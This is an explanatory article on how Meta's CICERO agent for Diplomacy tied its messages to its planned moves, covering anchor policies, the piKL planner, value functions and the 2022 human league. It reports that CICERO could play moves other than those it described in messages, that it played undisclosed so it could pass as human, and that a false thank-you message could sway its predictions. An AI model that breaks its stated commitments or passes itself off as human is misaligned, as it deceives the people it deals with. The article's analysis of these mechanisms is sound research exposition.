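# How CICERO tied its messages to its moves in Diplomacy

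## What is CICERO, and what problem did it have to solve?

CICERO is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that Meta, the company behind Facebook, built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Meta announced CICERO in November 2022, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented it as the first AI agent to play the game at a human level. Earlier programs had beaten the best humans at chess, Go and poker, where players gain nothing by talking to their opponents. In Diplomacy, almost every useful move needs another player's help, and the only way to get that help is to ask for it.

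CICERO had two main parts, a language model that wrote messages and a planning module that chose moves. The hard part was joining them. CICERO could lose an ally if it wrote about a move it was not going to make, and its plans would rest on bad predictions if they ignored what the players had just agreed. Meta's researchers therefore connected the two parts so that conversation shaped CICERO's predictions of what people would do, and the moves it then chose shaped its messages to them.

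### A supported move

The board is a map of Europe on the eve of the First World War, divided into 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player may keep one unit (an army or a fleet) for each supply centre they hold, and wins outright by holding 18. Each turn, the players first talk, usually in pairs, and then write one order for each of their units: hold in place, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, for a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water. A player's full set of orders for the turn is called an action.

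According to Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, every unit has a strength of one, and each support adds one. In an example from Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a German army is in Burgundy, and French armies are next to it in Marseilles and Gascony. If the army in Marseilles attacks alone, the two sides are equally strong and no army moves. If the army in Gascony supports the attack, the attack has a strength of two against one, and the German army has to leave.

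Now suppose that the army in Gascony is English. The arithmetic stays the same, but France needs England's cooperation. England must order its army to support the move from Marseilles to Burgundy, and France must order that exact move. If France sends the army somewhere else, the support has no effect. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so neither France nor England can wait to see whether the other has kept the agreement.

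Players are not bound by anything they say before giving orders. The rulebook even uses a lie to explain how units block one another. In its example, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. This stops the German army in Berlin from moving to Prussia, which in turn stops the German fleet in Kiel from moving to Berlin. Lying is legal, but Renegade Game Studios warns that a player who lies all the time will end up without willing allies.

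### Why practice against itself was not enough

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can learn by playing copies of itself until, on average, no opponent can beat it. That guarantee disappears in games with allies, because the copies may settle on habits that work among themselves but that no human shares. Bakhtin and colleagues had already run into this problem in a version of Diplomacy without talk, where a self-play method that was superhuman with two players did poorly among several humans.

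CICERO therefore had to learn from people. Its training data came from 125,261 games that people played on webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages between players.

### Policies, values and distance from human play

A policy gives a probability for each action a player can take. If England could only support France or hold this turn, its policy might be 80% support and 20% hold. Real turns offer vastly more actions. An imitation model produces such a policy by learning from recorded games what humans did in similar situations. Researchers also call this behavioural cloning.

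An agent that imitates people plays recognisably like a human, but it is easy to exploit. Meta AI's 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, describes a player who thanks the agent for agreeing to move its unit out of Paris when it had not agreed to do so. In the recorded games, people wrote messages like that only after a real agreement, so an agent that only imitates might leave Paris even when that is a blunder.

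Catching the blunder requires a measure of how good a position is. CICERO used a value function, which is a learned estimate of each player's final score from a given board position. Its inputs were the board and the recent moves, but not the messages. According to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, training it on the human games alone would have worked badly because the data held only about 100,000 final results, and a game's final result is a very noisy measure of how good any one position in the middle of it was. Meta instead trained the function through self-play, with a penalty that kept the simulated players close to human behaviour.

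That penalty, and a similar one that CICERO applied during real games, needs a way to measure how far one policy lies from another. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy τ it is

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / τ(a)],

where the sum runs over all the actions a. Take the imitation model's prediction for England, 80% support and 20% hold, as the reference. A policy with the same two probabilities has a divergence of zero, since both ratios are 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. For an even split the sum is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or −0.235 + 0.458, which comes to about 0.22. For 10% support and 90% hold it is about 1.15. The second policy has moved a little more than twice as far from the reference in percentage points, and its divergence is five times as large.

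The penalty for divergence is especially large for rare actions. If humans in England's position held only 1% of the time, the same even split would have a divergence of about 1.61, seven times the earlier figure. A planner with this penalty can still recommend something people seldom do, but only when the expected gain is large enough to outweigh it. CICERO's planning algorithm, piKL, weighed expected gain against divergence for every player whose moves it predicted. It measured divergence from the anchor policy, which is the imitation model's prediction given the board and the conversation.

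### One pass through the loop

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the whole process with CICERO playing Austria. It asks Italy to support an Austrian army moving from Vienna into Bohemia, and Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return.

CICERO adds the reply to the conversation record and starts the computation again. An imitation model predicts an anchor policy for each player from the board, the recent moves and the conversation. The planner then revises these predictions over many rounds. Actions that the value function rates well for the player concerned become more probable, while a penalty for divergence keeps the predictions near the anchor. Finally, the planner picks the action with the best expected score for CICERO, after a small adjustment for how well the action fits the conversation.

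That action goes into the intent, the set of sender and recipient actions on which a message is conditioned. For the intent, CICERO also chooses the action that would leave it best off among those Italy seems reasonably likely to play. The dialogue model, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Meta had fine-tuned on the webDiplomacy messages, then writes several candidate replies based on the board, the conversation and the intent. Filters remove candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or give the recipient information that would hurt CICERO's position. In the example, the remaining message agrees to Italy's request and specifies that the Austrian unit in Serbia will support the move from Greece to Bulgaria.

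CICERO recomputes its intents after sending this message, just as it does after receiving one, because each message changes the conversation. This repeats until negotiation time runs out. CICERO then plays the action it computed last, which may differ from the one it described in an earlier message.

This loop has two links, and the first is that messages affect CICERO's plan. In another of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, CICERO is playing France, is fighting England, and has just proposed a truce. If England accepts, CICERO puts the probability of an English withdrawal at 85% and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it cannot trust France, CICERO puts the probability of an English attack at about 90% and sends the same fleet against Edinburgh. The board is identical in both cases. England's reply changes what CICERO expects England to do, but not how CICERO values a given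 position, because the value function receives no messages.

An ordinary language model trained on Diplomacy messages would write what a human might plausibly say at a given point in the conversation, whether or not it matched any plan. CICERO's dialogue model received the planned actions, called the intent, along with the conversation, so that its messages would be about those actions.

Anchor policies and intents are easy to confuse because both consist of actions for CICERO and the other players. An anchor policy is a predicted probability distribution over what people would do, which CICERO computes from the messages before planning begins. An intent is one specific set of actions, mostly chosen by the planner. CICERO computes it before writing the next message and conditions the dialogue model on it.

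### The 2022 league

Meta tested the complete agent against people between 19 August and 13 October 2022, in 40 games of a league on webDiplomacy.net. These were "blitz" games, which limited negotiation to five minutes per turn so that a game fitted into two hours. CICERO faced 82 different opponents and sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play, roughly 130 a game.

In this league, an outright winner took the whole score. If nobody had won by the end of the game year 1908, the game stopped and the players divided the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. For example, if the final counts were 12, 10, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0, the leader would receive 48% of the score, the runner-up 33% and the third player 12%. With seven players, the average score was one seventh, or 14.3%.

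CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues correctly describe this as more than double the human average, but the scores in each game add up to 100%, so every point CICERO gained also lowered the average of the other six players. An even split among all seven would give each player 14.3%, and CICERO scored about 1.8 times that.

CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. In the full table that Brown and colleagues published, it was tenth of 83, but six of the nine players above it had played only one game, and a single good result can greatly raise such a player's rank. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, CICERO came second, behind a player who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

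These results are strong for the agent as a whole, but they do not separate the contribution of its messages from that of its tactics, since a player can do well in Diplomacy through clever moves, good negotiation or both.

The opponents did not know they were playing against a machine. The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players, but Meta gave no notice in the games that CICERO joined, and the league hid usernames during play. Brown and colleagues say they gave no notice because they wanted to see whether the agent could pass as human and expected people who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without dialogue, several players said they had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. Meta told all the participants afterwards and asked for their consent before publishing their games.

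No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone had noticed that CICERO was an AI, although one player voiced a suspicion in the chat after a game. CICERO sometimes contradicted its own plans or wrote things that did not fit the board. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these mistakes did not raise suspicion because players were short of time and humans make similar ones. They expected longer negotiation periods, in which players discuss their plans in more detail, to be a harder test.

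## How did conversation change CICERO's prediction of what people would do?

CICERO began its planning by predicting what all seven players, itself included, would do that turn. The board alone is a poor guide to this. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested how well language models predict the next board in human games of Diplomacy without negotiation. Qwen3-8B, after extra training on recorded games, got the whole board right in 30.8% of movement turns when it received every player's orders. When it received only one player's orders and had to predict the rest, that fell to 1.8%, about the same as assuming that nobody else did anything. The test is strict, since one misplaced unit makes the whole board count as wrong, but larger models did hardly any better.

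CICERO had the negotiations to go on as well, and they entered its predictions through the anchor policy.

### Seven players from one seat

The anchor policy came from BART-large, a language model that takes in one text and writes another. Meta trained BART-large first to predict the messages in the webDiplomacy games and then to predict the orders players gave at the end of the turn. Brown and colleagues thought a model that could already write Diplomacy messages was a better starting point for interpreting them than the original BART-large. Meta used the same design for two other models, both of which dealt with intents.

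For each prediction, the model received one long text containing the messages, every player's units and supply centres, recent orders, any votes for a draw, and settings such as the scoring system and turn length. The text also included a player rating from 1 to 5, where 5 meant roughly the top fifth of players. The rating let the model learn that strong and weak players act differently in the same position.

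The output was also text. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, it is winter 1901 and the model has to predict Austria's orders from England's point of view. The correct answer, written as a short string of abbreviations, is that Austria builds an army in Budapest and, the next spring, moves it to Galicia with support from Rumania. The army already in Galicia moves on to Silesia, and the fleet in Trieste holds.

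A language model writes a string of orders piece by piece, giving each piece a probability based on everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole action. If the model gives 90% to England's first order, 80% to the second given the first, and 95% to the third given the first two, the action has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%. Because each order depends on the ones already written, the model can learn that a supporting order belongs with the move it supports.

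England's point of view matters in the example because England cannot read Austria and Italy's messages to each other. Meta trained the model under the same restriction, which CICERO also faced in every real game. The model received only one player's conversations and had to predict the orders of all seven players.

During play, CICERO also had to account for messages that other players could not read. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that, to predict a given player's moves, it computed the anchor policy from the board, the recent orders and its conversation with that player. If CICERO and France were secretly planning to attack Italy, their messages should not have changed CICERO's prediction of Italy's moves, because Italy did not know about the plan.

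The model could take in only a limited amount of text. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, a CICERO researcher writing as MetaAI_Official said the limit was a few turns of dialogue, depending on how much the players had written. A promise from several game years earlier would usually have had no direct effect on the prediction.

CICERO's model had learned from games in which people sometimes said one thing and ordered another, so it could predict an attack from a player who had just promised peace. Another researcher in the Reddit session suggested that the model might detect some betrayals this way. CICERO had no separate step for judging whether another player was lying.

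### Cutting the choices down to 35

A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units has roughly 12 million possible actions. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), a turn can have more than 10²⁰ possible actions. No planner can compare that many, so CICERO reduced the anchor policy to a short table of candidate actions for each player.

CICERO started by drawing 30 actions per player from the anchor model. It drew them according to the model's probabilities, so most were actions people would be likely to take after this particular conversation. But 30 draws can easily miss less likely actions. An action with a probability of 5% has about a 21% chance of never being drawn (0.95^30), and one with a probability of 1% has a 74% chance. More draws would have helped, but drawing actions took a lot of computation.

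The anchor model would seldom suggest strong moves that people rarely make. CICERO therefore drew up to 1,024 more actions from a second model, which needed less computation, received no messages, and had learned some of these moves through self-play. CICERO kept the 30 actions to which the second model gave the highest probability, then used the anchor model to calculate how likely a person would be to play each one after this conversation. A strong but unusual move could enter the table this way, though with a low starting probability.

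CICERO kept the 35 of 60 candidate actions with the highest anchor probabilities. When preparing a message, it also added one action for itself and one for the recipient. These came from the imitation intent model, which predicts the actions that a human's next message would express. This guaranteed that the planner considered at least one action that suited the conversation.

The planner used only the relative probabilities of the actions in the table. If those actions together had 80% of the anchor model's probability, an action with 40% would count as 50%. The planner treated any action outside the table as impossible.

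Leaving out a good candidate could hurt CICERO's play. The penalty for divergence is large for rare actions and infinite for an omitted action, whose anchor probability is zero, so no expected gain can outweigh it. CICERO would not plan for an English attack that was missing from the candidates, or play its own best move if that was missing.

CICERO was most likely to drop strong moves that people almost never make, because it chose the final candidates by anchor probability, not expected score. But it could not drop all of them. The anchor model had supplied only 30 of the 60 candidates, so if all 60 were different, at least five of the 35 that remained had to come from the self-play model.

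Conversation could also add new actions to the table. If another player suggested a move that CICERO would not otherwise have considered, the message could make that move more probable under the anchor model, and so more likely to be drawn. One of the researchers confirmed on Reddit that CICERO would evaluate an unexpected suggestion and play it if it was good.

Turns lasted five minutes, so CICERO had little time to rebuild its table of candidate actions after every message. Once it had sent a message in a turn, it drew only 10 more actions for itself and for each player who had written since, and recalculated the anchor probabilities of all the candidates. An action with a 20% probability given the latest messages had about an 89% chance of appearing in those 10 draws.

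### Thanks for an agreement that never happened

Brown and colleagues measured how a false thank-you, like the one about the unit in Paris, changed an imitation model's predictions. In their example, the agent plays England, and the model gives a 94% probability to convoying an army to Norway, the natural way to continue England's opening. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England never agreed to this, but Russia would much prefer it because Norway borders Russia and Belgium does not. After that one message, the model gives an 85% probability to a convoy to Belgium.

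Before the message, CICERO gave England's move to Belgium a probability of at most 6%, or odds of about 1 to 16. Afterwards, the odds were nearly 6 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a change this large is justified only if players in Russia's position write these thanks about 90 times as often when England is going to Belgium as when it is not.

That may well have been true in the recorded games if, as Brown and colleagues suspect, such thanks usually followed a real agreement. The agreement would then have led to both the thanks and the convoy, so the thanks would have been a strong sign of the convoy even though they did not cause it.

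Someone who only wants to predict the moves in old games can ignore this difference, but it matters when an agent bases its own moves on the predictions. Thanking the agent for a convoy then causes it to order the convoy, and any opponent can send that message.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the same kind of error in a model that learns to drive by copying a person. The model receives images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, and this matches the recordings very well. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. An identical model that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives well.

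A model with this problem can still score well on ordinary tests, or even better than a model without it. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a driving simulator in which one model received the car's past positions and another did not. The model that received them predicted human driving better in recordings it had not trained on, but it had almost twice as many collisions when it drove. Testing CICERO's anchor model on human games it had not trained on would have the same weakness. The people in those games would also have thanked each other mostly for real agreements, so a model that treated every thank-you as a sign of a real agreement would score well.

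One position cannot show how common the error is, but Brown and colleagues found a related error in simulated games. They had one copy of CICERO play against six agents that took their moves directly from an imitation model. CICERO's average score was 32.0%, and a setting that made CICERO send about four times as many messages raised the score to 50.4%. Against six copies of CICERO, the same setting raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%.

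According to Brown and colleagues, people send many friendly messages to players they are already cooperating with, and the imitation agents learned this association and became friendlier towards anyone who wrote to them a lot. The finding is better evidence than the single position because it comes from hundreds of games and shows that the error affected results.

The same confusion could distort CICERO's predictions about other people. When Italy writes that it will attack Austria, the message is evidence about Italy's plans because Italy chose to send it. A message that CICERO wrote doesn't give the same kind of evidence about the recipient's plans. If CICERO thanked Russia for an agreement Russia had never made, the anchor model might predict that Russia would keep the agreement, when a real player would more likely be puzzled.

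De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs cause the expert's behaviour, either by asking the expert about selected situations or by trying out different policies. Meta left the imitation model as it was and used planning to lower the probability of actions that would hurt the player taking them.

### What makes the anchor human

CICERO used the same model to predict its own action, so the anchor policy for its own seat estimated what a person in that seat would do after the same conversation. The policy therefore reflected many human conventions, such as how players usually follow up an opening or which unit they expect an ally to support. It also gave weight to agreements, to the extent that people in the recorded games had kept them.

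The anchor policy gave weight to moves CICERO had agreed to, but it did not bind CICERO to them. Suppose CICERO had agreed to support Italy, and people in similar situations had kept such agreements four times out of five. The anchor policy would give about 80% probability to the support and 20% to other actions. CICERO could still choose one of the other actions if that action's expected score was high enough, and the anchor policy held no record that CICERO had promised the support.

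The anchor pulled CICERO towards what people usually did, whether or not it was moral. In positions where people usually turned on an ally, it made betrayal the likely action, however friendly the conversation had been. When CICERO was certain to lose and every action had the same expected score, only this pull guided its choice. According to one of the researchers writing as MetaAI_Official, CICERO might then retaliate against the players who had attacked it, as a person might.

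## How did planning correct those predictions and choose CICERO's own move?

The anchor policy's predictions could be badly wrong. For example, Russia's false thank-you led it to rate England's convoy to Belgium as likely. CICERO's planner reduced such errors by also estimating how well each action would turn out for the player taking it. If moving to Belgium would hurt England, the planner lowered the probability of that move, even if people had often made such a move after similar messages.

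The planner used piKL, an algorithm that *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced for Diplomacy without negotiation. CICERO first used piKL to predict the other six players' moves, then used a simplified form of it to choose its own orders.

### Expected score minus a penalty

piKL assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. For player i, it combines the two in one quantity:

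Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ represents the other players' policies, and uᵢ is the player's expected score. The anchor policy is τᵢ, and D is the KL divergence between πᵢ and τᵢ. The anchor strength, λ, sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the anchor. Scores are shares of the total, so 0.02 means two percentage points.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, the policy that maximises this quantity is

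πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) × exp[Qᵢ(a) / λ],

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected score of action a. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the planner calculates the right-hand side for every candidate action and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no benefit, because any gain in score equals the increase in the penalty. This is true when Q(a) − λ × ln[π(a)/τ(a)] is the same for every action, and solving for π(a) gives the formula.

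For any two actions, the odds of choosing one over the other under the new policy equal the odds under the anchor multiplied by exp(difference in expected score / λ). Each time one action's advantage in expected score grows by λ, its odds grow by a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose CICERO is predicting England's move, and the anchor gives 85% to Belgium, 10% to Norway and 5% to everything else. Norway is worth 0.02 more to England than Belgium, and all other actions are worth the same as Belgium. The 85% matches the false-thanks case, but the other values are invented.

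| Anchor strength λ | Factor for Norway | Belgium | Norway | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 52% | 45% | 3% |
| 0.001 | 485 million | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

At 0.3, an advantage of two percentage points hardly changes the prediction. At 0.01, the same advantage makes the two moves almost equally likely. At 0.001, the planner almost ignores what people usually do, and Belgium's probability falls to about one in 57 million.

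The table shows fixed expected scores, but these scores depend on what the other players do. For example, suppose England can attack either of two French supply centres and France can defend only one. If France is likely to defend the first, England should attack the second. France should then defend the second, which makes the first the better target again. A planner that kept only its latest prediction could switch between the two centres forever.

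piKL therefore averages its predictions over many rounds. In round t, it works out new policies from the current average and gives them a weight of 1/t:

πᵗ = [(t − 1)/t] × πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/t) × new policy

The tenth round makes up a tenth of the average at that point, and the hundredth only a hundredth. CICERO also used a small extra term that made the early rounds less decisive, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that removing it made little difference.

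Jacob and colleagues proved that the penalty limits how far a player's average policy can end up from the anchor. After enough rounds, the divergence is at most the highest possible score divided by λ. The highest possible score in Diplomacy is 1, so the limit is about 3.3 when λ is 0.3. That rules out moving all the probability to an action that the anchor rates at 1%, which would give a divergence of 4.6. When λ is 0.001, the limit is 1,000, which allows practically any policy.

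### Did this predict people better?

In Diplomacy without negotiation, Jacob and colleagues compared piKL's predictions with the orders people gave in 226 recorded games. They also had piKL play against six copies of the imitation model. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, a weak pull towards human play, it scored about 5% higher than a planner with no such pull and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

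In chess and Go, adding search to an imitation model improved its predictions of human moves. For chess players rated around 1900, for example, the share of moves it predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. People also plan ahead, especially strong players, so search can help a model predict some moves that imitation alone misses.

Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy results support the claim that piKL can play much better than imitation without predicting people any worse. Unlike in chess and Go, they found no clear improvement in accuracy. Bakhtin and colleagues cite this work for a stronger claim, that piKL models strong human players better than imitation in Diplomacy too. The games had no messages, so Jacob and colleagues could not test how well planning corrects an anchor skewed by a message.

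### Six types of player

Using a single λ means modeling every player as equally attached to human habits. CICERO instead used DiL-piKL, which draws a new λ for each player in every round. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version and suggested thinking of each λ as a type of player. A player with a high λ mostly does what people usually do, while one with a low λ looks for the best score, and each player's type is hidden from CICERO.

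CICERO used six equally likely values of λ, each about 3.1 times the one before: 0.001, 0.003, 0.010, 0.031, 0.096 and 0.3. In the invented example, averaging over the six types gives 50% to Belgium and 47% to Norway, which is close to the result for a single λ of 0.01.

Using six types instead of a single λ matters when one action is much better than the others. If Norway were worth 0.10 more to England, a single λ of 0.01 would make Norway more than 99.9% likely. The six types together make it only 69% likely and leave 30% for Belgium, because the types with a high λ still mostly follow the anchor. CICERO would then have to choose a move that also worked reasonably well if England missed its best option or did what it had said it would do.

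CICERO adjusted all six λ values to how uncertain the position was. It simulated 100 continuations up to the next movement turn and measured how much a player's estimated score varied among them. It multiplied each λ by √(variance + 0.01²) / 0.05. This factor is about 1 when the standard deviation is 0.05, which is typical at the start of a game. It rises to about 2 when the standard deviation is 0.10 and falls to 0.2 when the estimates do not vary.

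In an uncertain position, an action therefore needed a larger advantage to change the prediction by the same amount. Bakhtin and colleagues based this on an informal observation that people seem less sensitive to small differences in value when a lot is at stake.

On the first turn, CICERO also multiplied every λ by ten. The expected scores of different openings are close together, and otherwise CICERO would have favoured a few openings too strongly when λ was low. CICERO therefore predicted and played a range of openings closer to that of human players.

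The main evidence for modelling different types comes from Diplodocus, an agent that Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built for Diplomacy without negotiation. They compared it with an agent trained to play as well as possible against a pure imitation model. In games among a mixed group of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and the other agent scored 18%. The imitation model makes blunders that people would avoid, so an agent trained against it learns to exploit mistakes that human opponents won't make.

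In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%, compared with 23% for the agent trained against imitation. Each figure has a standard error of four percentage points, so these games alone do not show which approach is better.

Even with the anchor, Diplodocus played in unfamiliar ways. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus often gave up areas people would consider vital to defend and pushed into others that would be easier to hold.

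### One conversation at a time

CICERO could not plan for all seven players at once, because each simulated player would have reacted to private messages that the real player had never seen. Diplodocus could plan this way because everyone had the same information.

CICERO therefore ran the planner separately with each of the other six players. For France, it took the anchor policies for France and itself, both based on their shared conversation, and ran 256 rounds of DiL-piKL, each with the following steps:

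1. CICERO draws a λ for itself and another for France, and uses them to compute a policy for each.
2. It draws an action for each from these policies.
3. A model that receives no messages supplies actions for the other five players, given what France and CICERO are doing.
4. CICERO works out the resulting board, and the value function estimates both players' final scores.
5. These scores update the averages that the next round will use.

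The planner searched only one turn ahead and used the value function to estimate the outcome of the game from there. After all six runs, totaling 1,536 rounds, CICERO had a predicted policy for each of the other players.

CICERO also drew a varying λ for itself in these runs, because France did not know how closely CICERO would stick to human habits either. CICERO later used a fixed λ to choose its own move.

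The six predictions did not show how the other players might coordinate. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Germany has privately agreed to support a French move, and CICERO can narrow the destination only to Ruhr or Munich. If CICERO predicts the two players separately, it will often predict that France moves to one while Germany supports a move to the other.

To restore these connections, CICERO drew 1,000 combinations of actions for the other six players from their separate policies. It then used the model without messages, which had learned how players' actions tend to go together, to give each combination a weight:

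weight = probability of the combination / product of the separate probabilities

The model supplies both the numerator and denominator of this fraction. A combination gets more weight when it is more common than it would be if the players acted independently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts France is equally likely to move to Ruhr or Munich, and Germany is equally likely to support a move to either. Each matching combination has a probability of 45%, and each mismatched one has 5%. If the players acted independently, every combination would have a probability of 25%. Matching combinations therefore get a weight of 0.45/0.25, or 1.8, and mismatched ones get 0.05/0.25, or 0.2.

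Now suppose that, after talking to France, CICERO puts France's move to Ruhr at 80%, but it has learned nothing from Germany and still gives Germany a 50% chance of supporting each destination. Weighting lowers the chance that the two orders do not match from 50% to 10%, and raises the probability that Germany supports the move to Ruhr from 50% to 74%. What France told CICERO has improved the prediction for Germany, because France and Germany have probably talked to each other.

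All this took a lot of computing power. In the blitz league, Meta used machines with eight graphics processors, one for each of the six conversations and another to update the orders. CICERO still took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general-purpose language models on the full game, points out that CICERO's approach needed specialised components and extensive training on human games.

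### Learning what a position is worth

The planner could correct the anchor only if its estimates of the final scores were reasonable. The value function learned to make these estimates from games that CICERO's models played against themselves without any messages. Bakhtin and colleagues thought that simulating conversations in so many games would take too much computation.

A value function that ignored negotiation would have underestimated positions in which two players could help each other. Meta therefore trained an imitation model on several players' combined actions, which reflected their conversations, but not on the messages themselves. For instance, when two people had privately arranged a supported attack, the recorded orders contained both the attack and the support, so the model could learn that these orders often came together.

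This model stayed fixed as the anchor throughout self-play. In each position, a planner searched for combinations of the players' actions that would improve their scores while staying close to the model's predictions. Meta then trained the value function to match the average estimated value of the positions those actions led to. The planner picked one of the combinations, and the process repeated from the next position. Meta also used these games to train the model that didn't take messages as input, which later supplied the other players' actions in CICERO's planning.

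With 35 actions for each of seven players, there were about 64 billion possible combinations, too many for the planner to evaluate, so it used samples. It kept λ fixed at 0.03.

Meta's researchers compared CICERO's value function with one from a similar method that assumed players act independently. An agent using CICERO's function scored 55% against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, while an agent using the other function scored 47%. Against agents that did not coordinate, CICERO's function did worse, with 22% to the other's 26%. Its learned values assumed cooperation, which is useful in games with negotiation but wrong when nobody cooperates.

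Self-play also gave much better estimates than human games alone. CICERO's average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8% when Meta's researchers replaced its value function with one trained only on human games.

### CICERO's own move

CICERO now had a weighted set of 1,000 combinations of actions that the other players might take. For each of its own candidate actions, it calculated the expected score against that set. It then chose the action a with the highest value of

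u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a),

where u(a) is CICERO's expected score and τ(a) is the anchor probability of its own action. This is the same as taking the most likely action from a piKL policy with λ set to 0.003. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term is a deduction that grows as the action becomes less usual.

Suppose CICERO is now playing England in the invented example. The deduction is 0.0005 for Belgium, which has an anchor probability of 85%, and 0.0069 for Norway, which has 10%. Norway's expected score is 0.02 higher, so it still leads by about 0.014 after the deductions. CICERO orders the convoy to Norway, even though Belgium is 8.5 times as likely under its model of human play.

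Belgium would win only if Norway's advantage were less than 0.003 × ln(8.5), or about 0.0064. Meta's researchers wrote that planning eliminated the weakness that the false thank-you exposed. By this calculation, planning eliminates it when the move suggested by the false message is clearly worse, but the message can still affect the choice between two almost equally good moves.

An action that is ten times as likely as another under the anchor gains 0.003 × ln(10), which is about 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points of the final score. In the earlier scoring example, with final counts of 12, 10, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0, taking one more supply centre from the fourth player would have raised the third player's score from 12% to 16%. That gain of 4 percentage points is almost six times the gain from a tenfold difference in anchor probability, and roughly equal to the gain from a millionfold difference.

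CICERO's own promises affected this final choice only through the anchor, so a move only slightly better than going to Belgium was enough to outweigh a promise to do so.

These figures use the constant 0.003 unadjusted. Bakhtin and colleagues do not say clearly whether they adjusted it for the uncertainty of the position, which would make the anchor's influence vary from turn to turn.

The constant for CICERO's own moves was lower than five of the six values it used for other players. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted conversation to strongly influence what CICERO expected from others, while leaving CICERO free to avoid the usual human move when that move was poor. They describe the term as a way to prefer actions that fit the dialogue when several have similar values. Even so, the constant was 30 times as large as the one Diplodocus used for its own moves after the first turn. At Diplodocus's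 setting, a tenfold difference in anchor probability would have been worth only about 0.0002.

### Three replies to a truce offer

The example in which CICERO, playing France, offers England a truce shows the effects of both the anchor and the value function. Bakhtin and colleagues give three possible replies from England.

If England agrees, CICERO withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses, CICERO attacks Edinburgh and keeps the armies where they are.

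England's third reply also accepts the truce, but with different conditions. CICERO must move its army in Kiel to Munich and its army in Holland to Belgium, which would leave Kiel and Holland empty. CICERO withdraws the fleet but leaves the two armies where they are, because the planner finds that moving them would make France too vulnerable.

An agent that only imitated people might well have moved the armies. CICERO could instead accept the part of the offer that suited it and ignore the rest. Bakhtin and colleagues do not give the expected scores for these moves, so the example does not show how much they differed.

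### Handling lies without a lie detector

To predict what the sender of a message would do, CICERO used the anchor and the sender's expected gain from doing something else. It did not judge whether the message was true.

Suppose CICERO is playing Russia, and England says that its army will go to Belgium. In the invented numbers above, the anchor gives 85% to Belgium and 10% to Norway, where the army would threaten Russia. The prediction for Norway stays at 10% if England gains nothing by going there. It rises to 47% if England gains 0.02 and to 69% if England gains 0.10, so CICERO can prepare for the attack without deciding whether England is lying.

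This approach cannot distinguish an honest player from a liar if both have sent the same messages in the same position. It treats anyone who has a profitable alternative as a possible liar. It can also miss a lie if the value function underestimates what the liar stands to gain. Because the value function receives no messages, it cannot estimate what a player would lose later by becoming known for breaking promises. It does receive recent orders, so it could learn that attacking a neighbour often leads to retaliation.

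Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used CICERO's value function to build an actual lie detector, which they called CTRL-D. It looks for offers that are too good to be true. A program first translates a message into the orders that the sender is asking for and promising. CTRL-D then calculates three differences in expected score:

- The bait is how much the recipient would gain by accepting, if the sender kept its promise.
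- The switch is how much worse off the recipient would be after accepting if the sender did something else.
- The edge is how much the sender would gain from the recipient's acceptance while following that other plan.

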